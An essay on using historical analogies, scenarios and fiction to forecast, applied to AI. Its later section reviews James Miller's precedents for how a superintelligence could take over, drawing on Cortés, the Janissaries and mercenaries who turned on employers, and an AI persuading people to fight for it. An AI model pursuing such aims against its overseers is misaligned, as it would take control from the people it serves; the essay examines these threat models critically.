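The keyboard is the usual evidence for historical accident. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout is a relic of the typewriters of the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, which gave offices a reason to keep buying them. By the time August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, it was too late to switch, even though US Navy tests suggested that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days. Economists call this path dependence because the result depends on the order of events.

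Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one white ball. A player draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls changes a lot at first and then settles down. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, another draw changes the share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But before the first draw, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so a forecaster who knows the rules could predict that the share will settle, but not where. The economist Brian Arthur used models of this kind to describe competition between technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them.

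Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had compared its two groups of typists in ways that favoured Dvorak's layout, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved. In a 1956 government test, experienced typists gained at least as much from extra practice on QWERTY as from retraining on the Dvorak layout. Dvorak's supporters say that the man who ran that test was biased too. Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why no large employer had retrained its typists on the Dvorak layout if doing so paid for itself in ten days.

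If they are right, accidents mostly decide between alternatives that are about equally good, so it matters little if a forecaster gets the outcome wrong. But keyboards are an easy test of that idea, because an office that regretted its choice could buy different machines.

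## Analogies with earlier technologies

When a reference class shrinks to one or two cases, forecasters have too little to count and must draw an analogy instead. People often do this with AI, comparing it to electricity, the atomic bomb and the Spanish conquest of Mexico. These analogies have led to conflicting forecasts.

### From one case to another

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) writes the basic form of a historical analogy as AX:BX::AY:BY. An old event A and a new event B share a feature X. A also had a feature Y, so one infers that B will have Y too.

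Khong's example comes from a White House meeting on 21 July 1965, where President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball of the State Department argued against sending them. After three colleagues attacked his arguments, Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the Second World War began within a year. In Khong's notation, A is Munich, B is Vietnam, X is Western indolence and Y is a world war.

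This form doesn't require X to have caused Y. Czechoslovakia and South Vietnam were also both long, thin countries, and nobody would infer a war from that. A careful forecaster has more to do:

1. Pick a past case.
2. List the features it shares with the present one, and the ones it doesn't.
3. Work out which features produced the old outcome.
4. Check whether the same cause is at work now, and whether anything would block it.
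5. Only then carry the outcome over.

War followed Munich largely because Hitler meant to conquer eastern Europe and had an army that could do it, so the concession made his next move easier. Lodge needed to show that North Vietnam, or its Soviet and Chinese backers, had similar plans and means. Instead he inferred the outcome from the resemblance alone. North Vietnam won in 1975, and communists took Cambodia and Laos the same year, but no world war followed. By 1979 Vietnam had fought both Cambodia and China.

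A forecaster can put rough numbers on the steps of an analogy. Suppose she is 70% sure that she has found the real cause of the old outcome, 60% sure that this cause is at work now, and 90% sure that it would have the same effect again. The chance that she is right on all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 38%. In the other 62% of cases she falls back on a base rate of, say, 10%, which adds about 6 points. Her forecast is 44%, though a good analogy feels much more conclusive than that. Nearly all of the 44% comes from her guesses about causes, and the number of matching features doesn't enter the calculation.

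### Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu

Leaders tend to draw analogies from the last disaster. According to Khong, British and French leaders blamed the First World War on overreaction and rigid diplomacy, so they conciliated Germany in the 1930s, which led to the Munich agreement. Leaders then took from Munich the lesson never to conciliate. President Truman applied it to North Korea in 1950, and the British prime minister Anthony Eden applied it to Egypt in 1956, when Gamal Abdel Nasser seized the Suez Canal. Eden had judged Hitler better than most people did, but he still saw another Hitler in Nasser. American pressure forced Britain to withdraw.

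Levy (2009), in *Learning and foreign policy*, lists Korea, Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, Vietnam and the Gulf War as cases where leaders appealed to Munich. A precedent that seems to fit five such different crises can't be much help in telling them apart. Before the Gulf War, opponents of fighting appealed to Vietnam instead.

People may choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards. Khong tested this possibility by interviewing senior officials and reading newly declassified documents. Khong concludes that officials did think with analogies, and that three analogies can explain America's choices in Vietnam: Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954.

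Korea provides the best evidence that precedents shaped the policy. American troops had saved South Korea, but China entered the war when they approached its border. Somebody guided by Korea would send troops to South Vietnam and avoid invading the North, which is roughly what Johnson did. Munich alone would have justified almost any show of force. If officials had cited Korea only to defend a decision they had already made, it probably wouldn't match the details of the policy so well. But Johnson's advisers could also have worried about China simply because it bordered North Vietnam and had a very large army. Khong also had to rely partly on interviews given long after the events, such as Ball's in 1986.

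The officials could examine an analogy critically when they wanted to. Ball kept warning that America would end up like the French. Three weeks before the July meeting, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memo on whether the French defeat was a useful comparison. He pointed out that France had been fighting an unpopular colonial war under a series of weak governments. These differences were real, but Bundy left out the cause that turned out to matter, that the Vietnamese communists would go on accepting losses for longer than a foreign power would. The officials don't seem to have examined the Munich analogy even that closely.

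Khong counts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a better use of analogy. President Kennedy worried about repeating the blunders of 1914, and about an American air strike looking like Pearl Harbor in reverse, so he chose a naval blockade. He also had Munich in mind. These precedents supported different responses, which may have left him freer to look at the details of the crisis.

### Putting analogies to the test

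Psychologists can vary how closely a crisis resembles past events and measure the effect on people's decisions, which historians can't do with real decisions like those of 1965. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis and asked what the United States should do. Some read a version with trivial reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state. The reminders of the Second World War made students more willing to intervene, even though they were irrelevant to whether the United States should do so.

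Gilovich found the same thing with people judging their own field. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. The three studies had only 74 participants in total, none of whom had anything at stake. Still, the results fit a more general finding from cognitive psychology, reported in E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations*, that people who learn from history often mistake its striking features for the ones that mattered.

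It's harder to find out whether analogies can improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about what the parties in eight real conflicts would decide. The experts did little better than the novices. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 28% of the study's 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of the 35 low-confidence ones, a gap that could easily be chance.

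In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Green and Armstrong tried a procedure much like the first two steps above. Each expert listed past conflicts similar to the current one, rated the similarity, and matched each past outcome to a possible outcome of the current conflict. An administrator then turned the answers into a forecast. This takes the final judgement away from the experts, who might otherwise find reasons to reject what their own cases imply.

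The administrator's rule can change the forecast. Suppose an expert considering a pay dispute thinks of three past disputes. One ended in a strike, and she rates it 8 out of 10 for similarity. The other two ended in settlements, and she rates them 5 and 4. The forecast is a strike if the administrator goes by the most similar case, but a settlement, by 9 to 8, if he adds up the ratings for each outcome.

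Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. The structured forecasts were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working in groups didn't help.

This is encouraging, but the 60% may partly reflect who was in that group. Nobody assigned experts at random to have experience or to remember several cases. A conflict that reminds people of two or three others is probably also more ordinary, and ordinary conflicts are easier to forecast. Advanced AI would be at the unfamiliar end of the range, because nobody has direct experience of anything very close to it.

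Green got even better results without any precedents. He had students act out the conflicts, each playing one of the parties, and INFORMS reports that this cut the error by 47%. The students knew much less than the experts, but they had to respond to what the other side did. For conflicts, at least, working through the parties' positions seems to work better than looking for similar cases.

### Dynamos and factories

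People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often compare it to electricity, as Cowen did when he said that AI would take more than a year or two to absorb. Most of them rely on the version of the comparison in Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David wanted to explain why companies had been buying computers for years without much effect on national productivity.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David thought the factory buildings were a large part of the reason. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The whole system had to turn even if only one lathe was in use. Owners stacked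 their machines on several floors to keep the shafts short.

Early on, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in a lighter and cheaper building. But few would tear down a profitable factory to build a new one. They waited for old plants to wear out and for power to become cheaper, while engineers and architects learned to design the new kind. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David credited electric motors with about half the acceleration.

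His comparison did well as a forecast. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and Krugman (2026) says in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* that the history of electrification helped economists understand and predict this delayed payoff. A forecast that something will happen later is hard to disprove, but quite a few people in 1990 suspected that the payoff would never come.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use David's history to argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They think how quickly laboratories improve their models matters less than how quickly organisations can change the way they work. Factories had to find new floor plans and new ways to hire, train and supervise people, which they could do only by trial and error.

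One objection is that software spreads without anyone rebuilding a factory, since an office worker can open a chatbot in her browser. If the delay came from replacing shafts and buildings, most of it should disappear and the analogy fails at the fourth step, but much of it should remain if it came from learning how to reorganise work. A company that uses AI to draft reports in a minute but still sends them through the same three committees is like a factory that put one large motor on its old shaft.

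Surveys partly support both sides. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, about 40% of American adults said they used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only about 20% three years after the first mass-market model. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now two years old and the hours have surely risen, but they still show that access to a technology can spread much faster than serious use of it, a distinction often missing from the argument about software.

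A new company can also design its work around AI from the start instead of reorganising, as the owners of new plants did with electric motors, and take customers from older firms. The wait for productivity gains should therefore be shorter than it was for electricity, though we can't infer how much shorter from the history of the dynamo.

Even if the comparison with electrification holds, its forecast can shift by decades depending on where AI belongs in it. If ChatGPT corresponds to Edison's power station of 1882, the big gains should arrive in the early 2060s. But David compared the dynamo to the computer, which offices have now had for decades. AI might instead correspond to the small motor on each machine, the late improvement that finally brought large gains from electrification. In that case the gains could come within a few years.

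Krugman's objection is to relying on one episode. He calls electrification a good choice but wants people to give equal weight to two others, which would suggest different things about AI:

| Episode in the United States | What happened to productivity | What a repeat would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification, 1880s to 1920s | Little gain for decades, then a surge | Years of disappointment before a large payoff |
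| Postwar boom, 1940s to 1970s | Fast growth without radical new technologies | Growth may depend on something other than AI |
| Information technology, 1970s to 2000s | A long wait, then about ten good years | A payoff that soon fades |

The computer boom was also fairly small. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.9% a year during it, compared with about 1.5% before. Ten years at the faster rate leaves output per hour about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is very welcome but far smaller than the gains from an industrial revolution.

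The postwar boom may deserve less weight than the other episodes, however. The economist Robert Gordon thinks it came partly from delayed gains from electricity and the internal combustion engine. If he is right, the boom continued the first episode, and Krugman has closer to two cases than three. All of them also come from a single country. They are good reasons to widen the range of a forecast, but they give little support for any particular date.

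These episodes have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because they concern how long millions of firms took to benefit from a technology. A single laboratory could build a system that does great harm while most hospitals and insurers are still deciding whether to adopt an earlier one.

### The Manhattan Project

People worried about AI's dangers more often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, finds this comparison misleading. The bomb makers worked for the government and wrestled with their consciences, whereas he describes today's dangerous technologies as "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He also cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed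 the stock market.

Whether this difference matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the old case. Some people use the Manhattan Project to show how fast a crash programme can turn new science into a working machine. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the army had a bomb by the summer of 1945. For that purpose, it matters little whether taxpayers or bondholders provide the money, as long as there is enough.

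The source of the money matters much more for predicting whether the builders would stop if they learned their work was too dangerous. Investors who stand to lose a fortune have a strong reason to object to stopping, and so do people with pensions in the stock market. Tooze is right that nobody in 1942 faced this kind of pressure.

Private finance may well make AI harder to stop, but the Manhattan Project suggests that a large project can be very hard to stop even without it. The project's scientists had feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the others tested their bomb in July. Officials wanted results for the two billion dollars they had spent, the war with Japan was still going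 on, and the physicists wanted to know whether the bomb would work.

Tooze also complains more broadly that people choose historical analogies because they are comforting. When we fear a new fascism, we remember that the old kind lost, and when we compare AI to the nuclear arms race, we remember that the superpowers managed it. These happy endings comfort us more because nobody states them. People talk about the Manhattan Project, he says, and much less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

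Historical analogies aren't always consoling, though the ones Tooze cites are. Lodge brought up Munich to frighten people, and when Aschenbrenner compared AI to nuclear weapons, he was thinking of the false alarms that nearly started a war by accident. Tooze's handful of examples can't show whether people mostly pick consoling cases. That would require collecting every analogy in, say, a year of newspaper articles about AI and asking readers who don't know the theory to rate how well each historical episode ended.

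Tooze recommends accepting that we may be in a situation unlike any before. One reader replied in the comments that a new situation can still be explained by what led up to it. Tooze still makes comparisons himself, describing the present as a mixture of *Dr Strangelove* and films about Wall Street.

### The same conquest, twice

Two recent lists of precedents show how much a forecast depends on the choice of cases. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, is mostly reassuring. He compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology, its effect on work to that of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread to that of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. He then reviews seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that none was a true singularity, because societies eventually found ways to govern the results.

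One of Makrehchi's seven examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases between the continents after 1492. He says it caused massive demographic shifts but was "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". Many historians think the population of the Americas fell by 80% or more, and the Aztec and Inca states ceased to exist rather than absorbing the change. The Black Death, also on the list, killed at least a third of Europe's population. If these count as governable, a governable event could still be among the worst in history.

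A list like this is also biased toward good outcomes, because it can only include upheavals that left someone to write about them. Nuclear weapons come closest to an upheaval that would leave no one, and for them Makrehchi relies on the fact that deterrence and treaties have held since 1945. But if the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of avoiding one for those 81 years (0.99⁸¹). So the absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the danger was under control.

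Makrehchi doesn't rely on the nuclear comparison where it fails. He notes that a country needs rare materials and complex plants to build a bomb, while AI models spread cheaply once released. He therefore thinks that traditional treaties may be too slow. He concludes that AI's ordinary effects will probably be governable, but extreme cases may not be.

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which he wrote with a lot of help from AI, the economist James Miller (2026) describes thirteen ways an artificial superintelligence could go wrong and finds precedents for each. Several come from the same conquest that Makrehchi treats as absorbed. With only a small force, Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire through timing, terror and alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule. Miller thinks a superintelligence would have far greater advantages over us than Cortés had over the Aztecs.

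Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies and was helped by a smallpox epidemic. If the allies were decisive, the closest parallel would be an AI that persuades many people to fight for it, and the defence would be to ensure they have no reason to. If the disease was decisive, much less of the analogy applies to AI. Miller mentions both factors in his account of the Spanish conquests, but he attributes the result mainly to better strategy and coordination, which suits his comparison with AI.

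A list of conquests also leaves out the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez had guns, steel and horses too when he led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, but only four of them reached Mexico.

The same problem affects Miller's ten examples of hired forces that turned on or outgrew their employers. They include Rome's Praetorian Guard, which once auctioned off the throne, and Microsoft, which IBM hired to supply the software for its personal computer. Ten such cases would be alarming if there had been only twenty hired forces, but they would be 1% of a thousand. Miller doesn't mention the pope's Swiss Guard, 147 of whose 189 men died in 1527 while Clement VII escaped from an attacking army. Miller has since agreed that an essay, apparently this one, would have been stronger with some examples of successful defences.

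His most instructive case is probably the Janissaries, because the Ottoman sultans tried so hard to make them loyal. The sultans took boys from Christian families, cut them off from their relatives, raised them in barracks and kept them as legal slaves. For generations this produced excellent soldiers. Later Janissaries acquired wealth and connections in Istanbul, killed a reforming sultan and blocked changes to the army until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. The resemblance to AI is more than superficial, because developers also try to shape loyalty by training. But the Janissaries turned on the sultans after developing their own interests, and people disagree mainly about whether an AI system would develop its own.

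Miller's list is good evidence that such things can happen, which answers people who call the whole worry absurd. It can't show how likely they are. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* calls analogies aids to discovery, and several of his work well in that role. For example, he describes hospital record systems that doctors hate but that managers can't replace without months of disruption, and he warns that a bad AI system might be just as hard to remove. That is worth checking before a hospital buys one. (The same disruption would slow down its arrival, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.)

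Miller also gives an example from AI itself. OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o, and users who had grown attached to it protested until the company brought it back. This is better evidence about dependence on AI than the Ottoman Empire is. OpenAI later retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, a month after Miller's essay appeared.

A long list of precedents shouldn't count for much, because anyone with a good library could find dozens for almost any thesis, and a language model can now do it in minutes. A meaningful tally would need a rule for which cases to include, chosen before anyone knows how they turn out. Freitas-Groff (2023) made a start in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* by collecting reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, though he accepts that such a system would be in a real sense unprecedented.

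Makrehchi and Miller can draw opposite lessons from the same conquest because Makrehchi asks whether states and markets in general survived, while Miller asks what happened to the people who met a stronger opponent. Miller's question is more relevant to whether humans would keep control, but only if AI will act as an opponent. Writers have usually decided whether it will before they choose a precedent. Comparisons with printing or electricity assume that AI will remain a tool people use, while comparisons with Cortés or the Janissaries assume that it will pursue aims of its own.

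Evidence about AI systems themselves could help more. Makrehchi proposes five signs that AI is breaking with the past: simple trends stop predicting its performance; systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight; harms grow faster than audits can reduce them; computing power, energy and data no longer hold AI back; and changes overwhelm labour markets and schools within months instead of letting them adapt over years. These are sensible things to watch, but he doesn't say how large an improvement or how much harm would be enough, so two people could watch the same events and still disagree about whether AI had broken with the past.

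## Stories, scenarios and fiction

Forecasters who can't find a past case that fits can invent one, as novelists do. Nassim Taleb makes the strongest claim for literature in forecasting. In *The future will not be cool* (2012), an extract from his book *Antifragile*, he writes that technologists typically lack literary culture and calls this "a marker of future blindness".

His reason has more to do with history than with novels. He thinks that people without literary culture usually look down on the past, and that literature is about the past, "outside of the niche and isolated genre of science fiction". Science fiction is the one genre most people would consult about the future, but he thinks almost nothing that Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and later futurists imagined ever happened.

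Taleb's own method is to start from the present and remove whatever looks fragile, whereas most people picture the future by adding inventions to the present. He describes going out to dinner in shoes much like those of a man who died in the Alps 5,300 years ago, then sitting on a chair and drinking wine from a glass. He says someone in 1950 would instead have predicted space suits, nutrition pills and friends who appeared on screens.

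Elsewhere in *Antifragile*, Taleb gives the rule behind this example: the longer a technology has lasted, the longer we should expect it to last. If half of the technologies that reach any given age go on to double it, a 3,000-year-old chair design has an even chance of lasting another 3,000 years, and a ten-year-old gadget has an even chance of lasting another ten. This is a sensible base rate for what will survive, but it can't be used to predict what will arrive or how much it will matter. Dinner is also an example that favours his case. If he had described how he found the restaurant or told his friends he was running late, many of the tools would have been invented in his lifetime.

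Taleb offers little evidence that literary people see the future better, and mostly describes technologists he met at conferences and found inelegant. The blogger aphyr, in *The present will not be recognizable*, objected that mass literary culture is a recent product of engineering, which makes it odd to set the two against each other. Taleb had been more cautious about history a few years earlier. Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb* quotes a passage from *The Black Swan* in which he warns that history brings "plenty of illusions of knowledge" and is useful mainly for negative confirmation, or finding out what is false.

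### What a reader might gain

The case for literature would be stronger if it specified what literature gives a forecaster, which could be possibilities that nobody has considered. In *The World Set Free* (1914), Wells described aeroplanes dropping "atomic bombs" on cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. When he thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later, he wanted to keep his patent secret, and he said he knew what the idea would mean because he had read Wells. This is among the strongest evidence for fiction's value to forecasters, though Wells had taken the physics from a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and his bombs, unlike real ones, went on exploding for weeks.

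Such stories are much easier to find afterwards. Tiled with Pentagons' *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training* recommends a 1973 work by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, *A History of Bitic Literature*, as a "chillingly" prescient account of today's language models. The blogger chose it after language models existed, but a reader in 1973 would have had to pick it out from all the other stories about computers without knowing which to believe.

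Literature might also help people understand motives. Somebody who knows *Macbeth* has watched a man decide that he has gone too far to turn back, and may be quicker to suspect that the head of a company will think the same way after spending billions on a dangerous project. But the experimental evidence is weak. In *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (2013), the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read some literary fiction were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Larger studies that repeated the experiment did not find this effect. A few pages may be too little reading to make a difference, and no randomized experiment has tested the effect of a lifetime of reading.

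Writing fiction also gives practice in working out consequences. In May 1941, before the United States had decided to build an atomic bomb, Robert Heinlein published a story called *Solution Unsatisfactory*. In the story, the United States ends the war in Europe with radioactive dust, and then its leaders realise that other countries can make the dust too and that there is no defence against it. The only solution they find is a worldwide military dictatorship. Heinlein got the weapon wrong and the dictatorship never came, but he foresaw the problem governments faced after 1945.

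### Why details persuade

Adding detail to a story also makes it less likely to come true. The chance that two events A and B both happen is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The second factor can't be more than 1, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this perhaps the simplest law of probability and found that people often break it when the details fit their picture of the case.

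Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes at a forecasting congress in July 1982. Some rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others rated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for both an invasion and a suspension, although every future with both events also includes a suspension.

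One can partly defend the analysts. Each saw only one of the statements, and those who read about Poland were given a plausible cause that the others may not have thought of. Their higher estimate might therefore be the more reasonable one. If so, stories can improve a forecast by reminding people of a way the outcome could happen. The forecaster should then raise her estimate for the suspension itself to at least the figure she would give the story.

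Lack of imagination can't explain the result of another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Students chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it came up anywhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, yet 65% of the students chose the longer one. It has a higher share of green, so it looks more like what this die would produce.

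Planners in companies and governments write scenarios to open their minds, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this can lead people to give too much weight to too many possibilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had specialists imagine in detail the different ways that Canada's or Japan's future might go. Afterwards, the probabilities they assigned summed to more than one. The flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most.

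Suppose an expert puts the chance that Quebec leaves Canada at 30%. She then imagines three scenarios in which it leaves, where the main cause is an economic crisis, a quarrel over language, or a charismatic leader, and each seems 20% likely. Together they give a 60% chance of leaving, twice her original estimate. If she still gives 70% to Quebec staying, her total is 130%. Thinking through the scenarios may have shown her that 30% was too low, but if she raises it, she has to lower the chance of Quebec staying by the same amount.

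Even a scenario whose every step is likely soon becomes unlikely as a whole. In this one, each step has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| A laboratory automates most of its programming | 80% |
| This puts it well ahead of its rivals | 64% |
| A foreign government steals the system | 51% |
| The laboratory's own government takes it over | 41% |
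| The two governments sign a treaty | 33% |

Many readers would find the treaty easier to believe at the end of this story than if it were stated on its own. The whole story has a 33% chance, and each step would need a chance of about 96% to bring that up to 80%. A treaty is more likely than the story because governments could sign one without any theft or takeover. Someone who cares only about the treaty should cross out every step it doesn't depend on. Yudkowsky does this in *Burdensome Details*, where he interrupts a similar story about China and an arms race to ask, "Where did that specific detail come from?"

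### How the writers did

Cowen once challenged people who forecast AI to show how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, without selecting those who are famous for having been right. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, took this up. He commissioned a consultancy called Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein, three science fiction writers who owed their fame to entertaining people. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and had contractors score the predictions. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

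| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the third group | Share right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground traffic to travel a foot or two off the ground. In the same year Clarke described a world where people could reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and could do business from Bali as well as from London. Taleb's claim that such forecasts completely missed the internet therefore seems too strong. Heinlein got only one of his 17 hardest predictions right. He predicted in one place that people would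 probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, along with cancer and tooth decay.

Whether 45% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were, and none came with a probability. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Difficulty is hard to judge decades later. Gavin Leech, who worked on the scoring, often smirked at a claim and then realised that it had come true under a different name. Asimov didn't consider himself a prophet. According to the Big Issue, he said that his story *Everest*, which predicted that no one would climb the mountain, appeared seven months after two men reached the summit.

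Arb ignored fiction, so Heinlein got no credit for *Solution Unsatisfactory*. The exercise tests people who like thinking about the future, and we can't use it to judge whether their novels are a good guide to the future.

The programmer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. He scored everyone on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were clear enough and old enough to check. He put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, while a business partner of Kurzweil's had put it at 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

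Part of the gap between Luu's and Karnofsky's results exists because Luu scores more strictly. Karnofsky left out near misses, while Luu counts them as misses, which could lower Asimov's score to as low as 35%. Luu also refuses to score a statement that something "may well" happen, since it can't be wrong, while Arb marked one such statement as right. But Luu and Karnofsky were mostly scoring different people, and Luu agrees that the three novelists did significantly better than his futurists even when near misses count as misses.

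Karnofsky and Luu do overlap on Kurzweil. Volunteers had rated 105 of his predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky relied on a count of all the ratings, in which 52% were "false" and 12% "true". Luu objected that volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip, so he averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, and found that only three of the 105 (3%) rounded to "true". However, averaging pulls ratings towards the middle. If six people call a prediction true and two call it false, the average is 2, or "weakly true". Luu's method also lowers the "false" share, from 52% to 30%. Kurzweil did badly by either method, but the 3% figure understates his accuracy.

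Luu's more useful finding is that most of the bad forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. For example, Dixon correctly foresaw that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that by 2005 people would have a huge number of them at home. The best forecasts Luu found were in internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s by Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold, who knew the industry in great detail. Taleb would presumably expect engineers like these to forecast badly. But Luu admits that he chose his successful forecasters from memory, so we can't tell from them how often deep knowledge leads to good forecasts.

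Professional scenario writers have had similar trouble. Herman Kahn, whom some people call a father of scenario analysis, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. A later review judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for Open Philanthropy, interprets the book's forecasts as claims of 90 to 95% confidence. At 90% confidence and 45% accuracy, the Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every forecast a 50% probability. Karnofsky reasonably concludes that futurists can often say interesting and correct things, but can't tell which of their statements those will be.

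Karnofsky also expects today's AI forecasts to do better, because people have put thousands of hours into them. Luu answers that this effort is wasted if the result depends on a guess. His example was an Open Philanthropy model of when transformative AI would arrive, which depended heavily on the future price of computing power. Scott Alexander has since reviewed that model, and a reader quotes his review under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Alexander found that the model's author had been close on the price of computing but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Luu was right that one bad guess could ruin the model, although he suspected a different guess. The error made the model underestimate how fast AI would progress.

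### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story about AI called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions include American limits on chip exports to China, which he expected in mid-2024, and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy, which he expected in 2025. Both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

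This is an impressive record for a story with so many details. But Alexander, who wrote the review, was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, and people remember the post because it did well. To judge how much credit the post deserves, we would need to know what other well-informed people expected in 2021, including those whose scenarios are now forgotten.

Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then the rest of its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is still valuable to work things out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. That is a good reason to write a scenario, and the conjunction rule is only a reason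 not to believe the whole of it.

The detail also made it possible to check the story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the group's own assessment. They compared each measure with the scenario, worked out how fast reality was moving relative to it, and combined the results into an overall pace of about 65%. These are three of the comparisons:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
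|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The starting score on the programming test was 72%, so models gained 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the predicted pace. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%.

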